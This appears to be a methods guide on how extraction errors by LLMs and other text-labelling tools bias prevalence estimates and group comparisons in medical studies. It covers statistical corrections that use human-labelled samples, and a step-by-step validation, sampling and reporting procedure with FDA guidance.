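Language matters most when models have seen little text in it. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that nearly all of 56 LLMs did much worse on general medical tasks in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Differences between European languages seem smaller and harder to interpret. *LLM StructCore* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.69 on Italian hospital notes and 0.65 on their English translations, so translating notes first does not necessarily help. In the Finnish study, models trained specially for Finnish or for medicine were no better than general ones. In *Are LLMs Truly Multilingual?*, Kembu, Morandini and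 colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of open models on Italian records varied widely by disease, so an average for a language may be a poor guide to any single condition.

Some differences arise before any tool reads the text. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, cites a study in which 41% of the poorest children lacked relevant records, against 24% of better-off children. Models that predicted asthma also made more errors for the poorest group. Even a tool that read every note perfectly would find fewer of the poorer children's diagnoses, because doctors had recorded less about them.

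## What do extraction errors do to a study's results?

Extraction errors change how many cases a study counts, and they can weaken, create or reverse an association between a disease and something else. A tool's F1 score doesn't show which of these will happen, because that depends on how common the disease is and whose texts the tool gets wrong. Researchers can correct much of the error if people label a random sample of the same texts, but the corrected results are often only slightly more precise than results from the human labels alone.

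### Counting cases

Suppose 10,000 people answer a questionnaire and 5% of them have a certain disease. A tool labels their answers with a recall of 92% and a specificity of 97%:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool says yes | 460 | 285 | 745 |
| Tool says no | 40 | 9,215 | 9,255 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

In a study of 10,000 participants with a true prevalence of 5%, extraction errors could produce 745 labelled cases, of which only 62% are real. The study would then report a prevalence of 7.45%. Because most participants are healthy, false cases outnumber missed ones by seven to one.

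The tool's F1 is 0.74 here, but it would be 0.94 on a test set of 500 patients and 500 healthy people. F1 also doesn't show whether the errors make the prevalence estimate too high or too low. A tool that found 309 of the 500 cases and wrongly labelled 27 healthy people as cases would also have an F1 of 0.74, but the study would report a prevalence of 3.4%.

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the general formula:

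apparent prevalence = true prevalence × recall + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The total can be right even when many labels are wrong. With a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, a disease with a true prevalence of 25% also has an apparent prevalence of 25%, because there are as many missed cases as false positives. For the tool in the table, these errors cancel out at a prevalence of about 27%. The tool overcounts diseases rarer than that and undercounts more common ones.

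Collecting the terms that contain the true prevalence gives:

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0745 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0445 / 0.89 = 0.05, the true prevalence of 5%.

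The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of recall and specificity. If researchers checked 100 healthy people and found three false positives, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. A rate of 1% would give a corrected prevalence of 7.1%, while a rate of 8% would give an impossible negative prevalence. Errors in the recall estimate matter much less when the disease is rare. If recall were really 82%, the corrected prevalence would be 5.6%.

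Some published tools have far lower specificity than 97%. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, a review, lists results for a small Mistral model used to identify diabetes in the notes of 3,088 heart patients in Canada. Its recall was 91%, its specificity 86% and its precision 71%. These figures imply that about 27% of the patients had diabetes and that the model labelled about 35% as having it. If only 5% of a study's participants had diabetes, a model with the same error rates would label about 18% as having it, and about three in four of those labels would be wrong.

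### Comparing groups

Most studies compare groups, for example to see whether smokers have a disease more often than non-smokers. If the tool has the same recall and specificity in both groups, its errors usually make them look more alike than they are:

| True prevalence | Recall | Specificity | Apparent prevalence | True ratio | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 92% | 97% | 11.9% and 7.5% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
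| 1% and 0.5% | 92% | 97% | 3.9% and 3.4% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% and 5% | 50% | 100% | 5.0% and 2.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If a tool's error rates are the same in two groups, false cases raise the measured disease rate by almost the same amount in both, which pulls the ratio of the two rates towards 1. This effect is stronger for rarer diseases. Missed cases lower both rates by the same proportion, so they leave the ratio unchanged, even if the tool finds only half of the cases. A study that compares groups may therefore get a more accurate ratio from a tool that reports few false cases than from one that finds nearly every case but reports more false ones.

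False cases also make real associations harder to detect. With the tool from the example, a study of 10,000 people has roughly the statistical power of one with 5,500 people and perfect labels. If the tool made no false positives but still missed 8% of cases, the study would have the power of one with about 9,200 perfectly labelled people. *The Impact of Diagnostic Code Misclassification on Optimizing the Experimental Design* describes the same pattern in genetic studies. As a disease becomes rarer, labelling healthy people as cases reduces power more, while missing cases reduces it less.

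The label can also be the supposed cause instead of the outcome, as in a study of whether people with asthma take more sick leave. Suppose asthma raises the share of people who take long sick leave by 10 percentage points. Since 62% of the labelled group and 0.4% of the unlabelled group actually have asthma, the measured difference is about 6 points.

Bias is harder to predict when a study uses several extracted variables. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) shows that tools with identical recall, precision and F1 can bias a study's results by different amounts, because errors in one variable can be related to the values of another. The paper studies Cox models, which estimate how patients' characteristics affect the rate of an event such as death. In a simulation with four extracted variables, the software got one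 yes/no variable right for 76% of patients, and the estimated effect of that variable was half the true value. The 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but it did so in 3.8%.

### When errors differ between groups

The examples so far assume that the tool is equally accurate in every group. Suppose instead that one half of the 10,000 participants write longer answers than the other. Longer answers give the tool more chances to find a disease, but also more relatives' illnesses and past complaints to misread. In this invented example, the disease is equally common in both halves:

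| | Long answers | Short answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Recall | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| Specificity | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Real cases found | 240 | 220 | 460 |
| False cases | 190 | 95 | 285 |
| Apparent prevalence | 8.6% | 6.3% | 7.45% |

The overall figures are the same as in the first example, so the tool's F1 is unchanged. But the disease appears 1.4 times as common among people who write long answers, and with this many participants the difference is highly statistically significant. If women wrote longer answers than men, the disease would falsely appear more common in women.

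The errors can also reverse an association. If the true prevalence were 4% in the long-answer group and 5% in the other, the apparent figures would be 7.7% and 6.3%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the algebra for a comparison of two groups of equal size:

estimated difference = true difference + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2)

In the reversed example, the tool overstates prevalence by 3.7 points in the long-answer group and by 1.3 points in the other group. This 2.4-point gap turns a true difference of −1.0 points into an apparent difference of +1.4 points.

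A correction that ignores differences in error rates between groups can increase the bias. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the two groups in the table with the overall recall and specificity gives prevalence estimates of 6.3% and 3.7%, which raises the false ratio from 1.4 to 1.7. Using each group's own recall and specificity gives the correct 5% for both, but researchers must then measure them separately in each group. Goldstein and colleagues advise researchers to assume that error rates differ, because validation studies are usually too small to rule out a difference.

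A model update between two rounds of a survey has the same effect. If the update lowers specificity from 97% to 96%, measured prevalence rises from 7.45% to 8.4% even though true prevalence stays at 5%.

#### Clinical examples

A treatment can cause errors that differ between a study's groups. *Identification of recurrences in women diagnosed with early invasive breast cancer* compares routine English health data with the results of a clinical trial. For the first five years, the two sources disagreed about the women who received the trial treatment, probably because the routine data recorded the treatment as a sign that the cancer had spread. A researcher using only the routine data could have concluded that the treatment was harmful. The routine data also counted cosmetic operations as recurrences in both groups. Once the researchers ignored such events in the first year, the control group's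 five-year risk of recurrence was 23.7%, close to the trial's 22.1%.

These were coded data, but an LLM that infers a disease from a medicine could make the same mistake with free text. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a hypothetical LLM that searches patients' notes for side effects of a new antibiotic. If its error rates differ between patients on the new drug and those on the comparison drug, the estimated risk will be biased, and another LLM may give a different estimate.

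Extraction errors can also depend on other information in the text. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports that LLMs tended to infer drug use from mentions of smoking or alcohol in clinical notes, and that their accuracy differed between men and women. A study that used the LLMs' output as data would probably overstate the link between smoking and drug use.

A few extraction errors can have a large effect on a study's results when one of the groups being compared is small. *New method for determining breast cancer recurrence-free survival* compares three versions of an algorithm with a manual review of patient records. The versions designed for high accuracy and for high precision gave results consistent with the review, but the version designed to find as many recurrences as possible gave a different estimate of the effect of chemotherapy. More than nine in ten patients had received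 chemotherapy, and only ten with a recurrence had not, so misclassifying a handful of patients could change the result.

Strict labelling can also bias a study's sample. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* notes that many definitions in health-record research require several pieces of evidence before a patient counts as a case. The resulting cases may not represent everyone with the disease. In a survey, a tool that recognises only formal disease names might find mostly people who have seen a specialist.

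### Do labelling choices change real conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how labelling errors affect a study's conclusions, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets. They had 18 LLMs label texts such as tweets, party manifestos and open-ended survey answers, with several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels produced a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction.

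About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, compared with 50% with the smallest. GPT-4o reported a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where none existed, and missed 32% of the real differences. Even when the models correctly found a difference, their estimates of its size were off by 41% to 77% on average.

High label accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results near the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05) were the least reliable.

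Researchers can also get the result they want through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one tested combination produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

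These figures probably overstate the risk for disease labels. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tasks were about politics or opinion, which are more subjective than whether someone reports asthma. More than half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which may be unusually sensitive to how an LLM reads that word. The study also treats the human labels as the truth and counts p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 as opposite conclusions, though they are nearly the same result. A second set of human labels would have changed some conclusions too, but the study doesn't show how many.

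*A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026) found that a survey's results were almost identical whether the researchers, student assistants or any of eight LLMs coded the answers. The researchers asked 1,419 young Americans whether they would date a supporter of the other political party, and sorted the answers into 15 categories. Two student assistants and the LLMs then coded the same answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the researchers more closely (kappa 0.72) than the students did (0.65 and 0.66). The researchers then compared the coded answers with people's reactions to dating profiles in an experiment. People who said they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted much more negatively to profiles of the other party's supporters than those who were willing.

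This is a favourable case for LLMs. The analysis grouped the 15 categories into four broad ones, so many coding errors no longer mattered, and the smallest of the four still contained 13% of the answers. The effect was large because the answers and the reactions to profiles measured nearly the same attitude. A study of a disease that affects 1% of participants and is weakly linked to a risk factor would have much less room for error. The two papers are therefore compatible, as Baumann and colleagues also found less risk where the differences between groups were larger.

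### Correcting the results with human labels

Two closely related methods combine machine labels for every text with human labels for a small random sample. Both use the sample to measure how much the machine labels bias the study's result, and then subtract that bias.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average, such as a prevalence:

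corrected prevalence = tool's prevalence in the unchecked texts − (tool's prevalence in the checked texts − human prevalence in the checked texts)

The part in brackets is the tool's measured error, which the paper calls the *rectifier*. Suppose that people check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and find 50 cases. The tool labels 74 of the same 1,000 people as cases, so it overstates prevalence by 2.4 points. Among the other 9,000 people, it labels 671, or 7.5%. The corrected prevalence is 7.5 − 2.4 = 5.1%. The 95% confidence interval is:

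corrected prevalence ± 1.96 × √(variance of the tool's errors / n + variance of the tool's labels / N)

Here n is the number of checked texts and N the number of unchecked ones. An error is the tool's label minus the human label, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Because N is large, the width depends mostly on the tool's errors. The table applies the formula to 1,000 checked and 9,000 unchecked answers, with a true prevalence of 5%:

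| Labels used | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 |
| With a tool of 92% recall and 97% specificity | ±1.2 |
| With a tool of 92% recall and 99.5% specificity | ±0.7 |
| With a tool of 91% recall and 86% specificity | ±2.3 |

The tool from the worked example adds little precision, even though it labels nine times as many texts as people do. A tool with very few false positives halves the margin of error. A tool with the Mistral model's error rates on diabetes makes the estimate less precise than it would be without the tool. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with an automatically set weight that lets the method rely more on the human labels when the tool is poor.

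Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the checked and unchecked texts come from the same population, which random sampling ensures, and that the tool is independent of the data in the study. A team that refines its prompt on the 1,000 checked answers breaks the second assumption, because the tool will then make fewer errors on those answers than on the rest. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the tool is or what kinds of error it makes. It also works for regression, which can estimate differences between groups.

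#### Design-based supervised learning

In a simulation by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), a regression using machine labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their paper, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, presents a method to address this problem when the label is the regression's outcome.

The method first trains a model to predict the human label from the machine label and other available information. It then gives each person a *pseudo-outcome*:

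pseudo-outcome = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for checking. An unchecked text keeps its prediction as its pseudo-outcome. Suppose the prediction is 0.62 and researchers check one text in ten. If the checker finds the disease, the pseudo-outcome is 0.62 + 10 × 0.38 = 4.42, and if not, it is 0.62 − 10 × 0.62 = −5.58. These values are not meaningful for individuals, but their average is right because each checked text also represents nine similar unchecked ones. Researchers then use the pseudo-outcomes in place of the labels in the regression. To avoid overfitting, they train the model that predicts a person's label only on other people's data.

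The main assumption is that researchers know the probability π of checking each text, and that π is never zero. They can check some kinds of text more often than others, as long as they record the probabilities. A team that checks only the texts its tool labelled as cases breaks the assumption, because π is zero for all other texts and the team cannot find missed cases.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the LLM was 78% accurate, and its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimates was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so most of the benefit came from the human labels.

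#### How much do the corrections help?

Baumann and colleagues also tested design-based supervised learning and a related method. Both greatly reduced false discoveries, but their miss rate for real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of uncorrected labels. Uncorrected labels miss fewer partly because they make a study look more precise than it is, which produces more significant results, both true and false. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, at about 20%. For a team with a weak tool and time to label 1,000 answers, the machine labels may not be worth using in the final analysis.

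When researchers can't label a random sample from their own study, Goldstein and colleagues suggest a *probabilistic bias analysis*. This uses the tool's estimated error rates from an earlier validation study to simulate each person's true disease status many times, and repeats the study's analysis each time. The spread of results shows how much the errors could affect the findings. Goldstein and colleagues call this a sensitivity analysis, not a true correction, because it doesn't account for some simulated results being more plausible than others.

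Other corrections apply when the extracted disease is the supposed cause. Sondhi's method needs a matrix that shows how the true variables relate to the extracted ones. A company that sells extracted data could supply this matrix without sharing patient records. In the simulation described earlier, the correction removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true value at least 94% of the time. In a harder simulation, that share fell to about 88% or lower for yes/no variables such as disease labels. The method also assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to the outcome once the true variables are known.

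*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a hand-labelled sample to correct a treatment variable labelled by an LLM. The treated group made up 13% of the texts, and the LLM missed 55% of those. Correcting the misses removed all of the bias and correcting the false positives removed none, which is an exception to the rule that false positives do most of the harm. However, the precision of the corrected estimate depends on the number of misses in the hand-labelled sample, and a random sample of 250 texts would contain only about 18.

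## What should a research team check before trusting the output?

A team should test the exact tool it plans to use on a sample of its own texts, against labels that people made without seeing the tool's output. Published scores can help a team choose which tools to try, but they cannot replace this test. The team should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because it is hard to set a neutral one afterwards.

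### The procedure

#### 1. Define the label and its use

The team must first choose an exact label, such as "doctor-confirmed asthma, ever". In *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance on health records in drug studies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks researchers to define both the medical criteria for the disease and the codes, searches or prompts that will find it in the data. Writing both definitions shows early whether the text contains enough information to apply the medical criteria. For example, criteria that require lung function tests would be hard to apply to survey answers, which rarely mention them.

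Which errors matter depends on how the team will use the labels. A team inviting people with a rare disease to a clinic can tolerate false cases, because the clinic will identify them, but it won't invite the people the tool missed. False cases are usually more harmful than missed cases when a team compares disease rates between two groups.

#### 2. Set acceptance limits

Suppose a team decides that at least 80% of the cases a tool identifies must be real. If 5% of 10,000 participants have the disease and the tool finds 90% of them, it finds 450 real cases, so the team can accept at most 112 false ones. That requires a specificity of at least 98.8%. The lower end of the confidence interval for specificity should meet this limit, because a poor tool can score well on a small sample by luck.

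The team also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the tool fails. One option is for people to read every record the tool marks as positive. FDA describes this approach for neural tube defects, a rare group of birth defects. Researchers start with a broad search that misses few cases, then check each possible case it finds. If a tool marks 750 of 10,000 answers as positive, people read those 750 and remove nearly all the false cases, but they don't find the cases the tool missed.

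#### 3. Write annotation rules

Annotation rules tell the people who label the texts how to handle unclear answers, such as "?asthma", diabetes during pregnancy or a medicine listed without a disease. Without rules, people decide differently, as the Spanish doctors did about kidney stones. Two people can test draft rules on about 50 records, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), a Stanford study of clinic notes on interstitial lung disease (inflammation and scarring of the lungs), is a useful example. Three specialists answered the same written questions as the LLMs, so people and software used the same definitions. The rules covered many borderline cases. For example, an emergency room visit did not count as a hospital stay, and the researchers used the doctor's final assessment when two parts of a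 note disagreed. They also deliberately chose and wrote down a rule that inferred the disease from treatment with either of two drugs for lung scarring.

#### 4. Separate development records from test records

A team that improves a prompt by studying its errors on certain records will get an unrealistically high score on those records. The Stanford researchers therefore wrote and revised their prompts using notes from 10 patients until GPT-4o got every answer right, then tested them on notes from 100 other patients. A tool that is wrong up to 26% of the time can still get 10 notes right, so the perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy.

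The team should split development and test records by person, because notes about one patient repeat the same phrases. If the team changes the prompt after seeing errors on the test records, those records become development records and the team needs new test records. Unpublished texts are best for testing LLMs. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, notes that LLMs train on vast amounts of public data, so public test sets may not be independent of the training data.

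#### 5. Build a simple baseline

A word list with a few negation rules takes little time to write for a common disease. If the list already finds 95% of asthma cases with few false positives, an LLM can add little. If an LLM scores lower than the list, the team should look for a fault in the prompt or software.

Many studies don't compare LLMs with a rule-based system. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 LLMs found six symptoms in 1,000 short complaints recorded by doctors in Wuhan, China. Macro F1 ranged from 0 to 0.89 depending on the model and prompt. The study tested no rules, so it is unclear whether the best model would have beaten a list of words for diarrhoea, fever and the other symptoms. The Stanford study had no rule-based comparison either.

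#### 6. Fix and record the model and prompt

The test result applies only to the version the team tested. The team should record the full prompt, the dated model version, the service that ran it, the date and all settings, including defaults. In the Stanford lung study, the hospital's gateway passed requests to models by a general name such as "gpt-4o" and did not report which dated version had responded, so the researchers could not recover that information afterwards. A team that uses such a gateway should ask its operators to keep the version fixed or to announce changes.

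The code that reads the LLM's answers can also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues told their models to reply in JSON, and when their software found no JSON in a reply, it recorded that the patient had no symptoms. Counting unreadable answers separately would show how often formatting failures are recorded as an absence of symptoms.

#### 7. Sample the negatives as well as the positives

A team that checks only the records the tool marked as positive can measure precision but cannot find the cases the tool missed. The FDA warns that precision alone is inadequate for common outcomes, where false positives and missed cases are both frequent.

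The sample must also include records that an earlier filter removed. Zhang and colleagues first selected records with keywords for intestinal symptoms, then drew their 1,000 complaints from those records. Their recall scores therefore leave out any patient who described such symptoms in other words. This matters less for comparing models, which was their aim, but a team that used the same pipeline to count cases would overestimate its recall.

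#### 8. Have two people label without seeing the tool's output

Seeing a tool's answers can bias the people labelling the data, as may have happened on ORIGINS. In Wuhan, two trained raters finished labelling before any model ran, so they could not see its answers. Their mean kappa was 0.92. At Stanford, three specialists labelled independently and then agreed on a final answer, without seeing the LLMs' output at either stage.

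If the team labels records before running the tool, it cannot use the tool's output to choose which ones to label. To do that, it can run the tool first, then mix the chosen records and hide where each came from. FDA also recommends hiding each patient's treatment or exposure group from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that someone took a certain drug may look harder for its side effects, which would create a difference between the groups.

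#### 9. Compare sites, periods and patient groups

A difference in accuracy between groups can create a false association, as the previous section showed. A research team should therefore check accuracy in each group the study will compare, and for each site, questionnaire wave and language. In surveys, comparing accuracy on short and long answers is also useful.

These comparisons need many records. A team needs about 200 true cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% recall. A rare disease usually has too few cases for this, so the team should report each group's confidence interval instead of claiming that the tool is equally accurate for all groups.

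#### 10. Repeat the run

Repeated runs show how many labels depend on chance. The Stanford researchers asked each model every question about each note ten times. With ten questions, this cost between about 5 cents and $10.50 per note, depending on the model. At those prices, 10,000 notes would cost between about $500 and $105,000, so most teams will repeat the run only on a sample. If no label changes in 300 records, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% would change in the full set. Records whose labels do change are good candidates for a person to read.

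#### 11. Recheck after any change

Error rates can change with a new model version, an edited prompt, a compressed model, a reworded question, a new site or a different answer format. When the Stanford researchers asked two LLMs to choose one type of lung disease instead of answering yes or no about each, accuracy fell to 91.1% for the larger model and 88.0% for the smaller one.

The quickest recheck is to run the old and new versions on the same texts and have people read the records on which they disagree. This shows whether the new version is better or worse, but it does not reveal errors that both versions make, so the team still needs to label some new random records from time to time. In a cohort study with several waves, the team can also run the new version on the earlier waves so that the same version has labelled all of them. Medical practice and coding habits shift over time even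 if the tool stays the same, and the FDA advises testing on more recent data when this happens.

### How many records to label

The number of records depends mainly on how many true cases the sample contains, because recall is a share of the true cases. For a 95% confidence interval:

true cases needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 true cases. A random sample must contain about 2,800 records to include that many if 5% of people have the disease, and about 13,900 if 1% do. Reading 2,800 survey answers may be feasible, since at 15 seconds each they would take each annotator about 12 hours. At ten minutes each, 2,800 hospital records would take 467 hours.

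#### Zero errors in a small sample

A team that finds no errors in 100 records cannot rule out an error rate of about 3%. If a tool wrongly labels 3% of healthy people as having a disease, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 100 of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after *n* records without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

For a disease that affects 1% of 10,000 people, a 3% false-positive rate would produce 297 false cases alongside at most 100 real ones. To show that specificity is at least 98.8%, the limit in the earlier example, a team would have to label about 250 people without the disease and find no errors. If it finds even a few, it needs a larger sample.

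#### Stratified sampling

A team can reduce the labelling work by dividing the records into groups (strata) and labelling a larger share of the records in groups where true cases are likely. Dividing them only by the tool's answer helps to measure precision but not recall, because uncertainty about recall comes mostly from missed cases, which are thinly spread among the many records the tool marked negative.

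A better design adds a deliberately broad search, which flags any answer with a loosely related word such as "inhaler" or "wheezy". In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 people have asthma. The tool marks 750 people, of whom 450 have it. The broad search flags another 750, of whom 45 have it, and five more cases are among the remaining 8,500. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for three ways of choosing 1,000 answers to label:

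| How the team chooses 1,000 answers | Margin for precision (points) | Margin for recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | ±11 | ±8 |
| 500 tool positives, 500 tool negatives | ±4 | ±11 |
| 100 tool positives, 300 flagged by the broad search, 600 others | ±10 | ±5 |

The last design measures recall about as precisely as 2,800 randomly sampled answers would. An even split between positives and negatives measures recall less well than a random sample.

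The team then has to *reweight* the results, because it labelled different shares of each group. Each labelled answer counts for the number of answers it represents:

| Group | Answers | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool says yes | 750 | 100 | 60 | 7.5 | 450 |
| Tool says no, broad search says yes | 750 | 300 | 18 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 8,500 | 600 | 0 | 14.2 | 0 |

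The estimated recall is 450 / (450 + 45), or 91%, close to the true 90%. Without weights, the team would calculate 60 / (60 + 18), or 77%, because it deliberately sampled missed cases at a higher rate than found ones. The correction methods in the previous section also need these selection probabilities, so the team should store them with the labels.

Finding no cases in 600 answers from the last group does not rule out a rate as high as 0.5%, which would mean about 42 missed cases among the 8,500 and a recall of only 84%. If the broad search uses a short word list, the team should label more of the answers it did not flag.

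### How often do studies make these checks?

Most published tools have had only some of these checks. Liu, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, reviewed the 15 studies they found that used software to transfer information from free text into clinical registries, which are databases of patients with a particular disease or treatment.

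| Practice | Studies, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Reported at least two annotators | 6 |
| Reported kappa between annotators | 3 |
| Tested on later records | 3 |
| Tested at other sites | 1 |
| Tested on public benchmark data | 1 |
| Did no external validation | 11 |
| Made the source code available | 7 |
| Released the rules or trained model | 2 |
| Shared the data | 1 |

One heart surgery study tested on both later records and records from other sites, so it appears in two rows. Its F1 of 0.455 was the lowest in the review. The tasks differed too much to attribute the low score to the stricter test, but it is a reason to be careful with the higher scores of tools that researchers tested only on records from the same source.

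Five of the 15 tools were already filling real registries, and three of those five had no external validation. External validation matters less for a tool that reads only records from the hospital where it was built, but one of the three, for heart disease in China, used records from 15 sites. A test on held-out records from the same period also cannot show whether a tool will keep working as doctors' habits change.

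The review has little information on LLMs. Its search ended in June 2025 and found one study that used generative models, and that study's test set had 25 pathology reports. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the systems are still experimental.

### Reporting checklists and regulators' guidance

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting checklist for researchers who develop or evaluate LLMs in medicine. Its items include the data, the model and prompts, code sharing, fairness and the setting where the model would be used. A team can use it from the start to decide what to record, but completing it doesn't mean the tool works well.

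Reporting is often incomplete. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, applied the checklist and found that many studies left out details of their prompts and data. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight chatbot studies, found that none published its prompts in full and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. Neither review covers disease extraction, but missing prompts would be just as serious there because nobody could rerun the labelling.

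Other checklists may fit better. Zhang and colleagues followed STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and suits a comparison of labels with a reference standard. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes COREQ+LLM, a planned checklist for qualitative research with LLMs that teams sorting open answers into themes may later be able to use. None of these checklists replaces a sample-size calculation. The Stanford researchers chose 100 patients for what they called a proof of concept and noted that no established sample-size guidelines exist for evaluating LLMs.

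#### The FDA's documents

The FDA's July 2024 guidance on health-record data is final but not binding. It applies to studies that companies submit to support decisions about drugs, though its advice on validation would suit most research with health records. If a study uses AI to extract data from text, the FDA recommends that the protocol state the algorithm's assumptions and settings, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its training, and how the researchers validated it. The FDA also recommends testing the algorithm on a representative sample of the study's own population and calculating how much misclassification could change the results.

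A second document, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), deals with AI models directly. It sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, which the document calls the *context of use*.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
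7. Decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The first three steps draw on a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices.

According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society, the risk depends on how much the model contributes compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. An LLM that suggests possible cases for doctors to confirm would therefore need less evidence of reliability than one whose labels serve as a trial's main outcome. The principle is sensible for academic teams too, although the document covers only data that support regulatory decisions about drugs.

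The document appeared as a draft in January 2025. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026, and Drug Discovery News lists it as "still pending finalization". Meanwhile, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in January that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had published ten joint principles for AI in drug development.

The FDA also plans guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to a July report (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The timing is uncertain. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Anyone looking for the current version should search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because the FDA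 now uses the second term in place of the first under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

### Consent, privacy and where the model runs

Before sending any text to a tool, the team needs to check whether the participants' consent or an ethics committee's waiver covers this use. Stanford's review board waived consent because the study only looked back at existing records and posed minimal risk. In Wuhan, the researchers did not need consent because the records were anonymised. Participants in a cohort study, however, have signed a form that may say who will handle their answers. If the form does not cover processing by an outside company, the team should ask its ethics committee before sending anything, and can add such processing to the form for the next wave.

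Removing names from free text reduces the risk of identifying someone but does not make the text anonymous. Both studies used patterns to find identifying details such as names, and the Wuhan researchers also masked phone numbers and addresses. Such patterns would miss "my brother runs the village bakery and has Huntington's", which could identify a whole family. The risk is greater with rare diseases, since the disease alone may identify someone in a small town.

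#### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, so the text leaves the institution. The Stanford researchers signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that allowed them to send identifiable health information under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They removed names, dates of birth and record numbers as an extra precaution. Teams in other countries need an equivalent contract under their own law. It should state how long the provider keeps the text, whether it may use the text for training, and which country the computers are in.

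#### Local models

A local model, which runs on the team's own computers, was the only option in Wuhan because the health data platform had no internet connection. All 12 models ran on one workstation with a 48 GB graphics processor. The best one, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, took 3.64 seconds per complaint, so 100,000 similar texts would take about four days.

Local models of similar size perform very differently. With the same hardware and texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored between 0.35 and 0.40, while Qwen3 scored between 0.78 and 0.89. Changing from the researchers' most basic prompt to one with fuller instructions raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 0.63 to 0.85.

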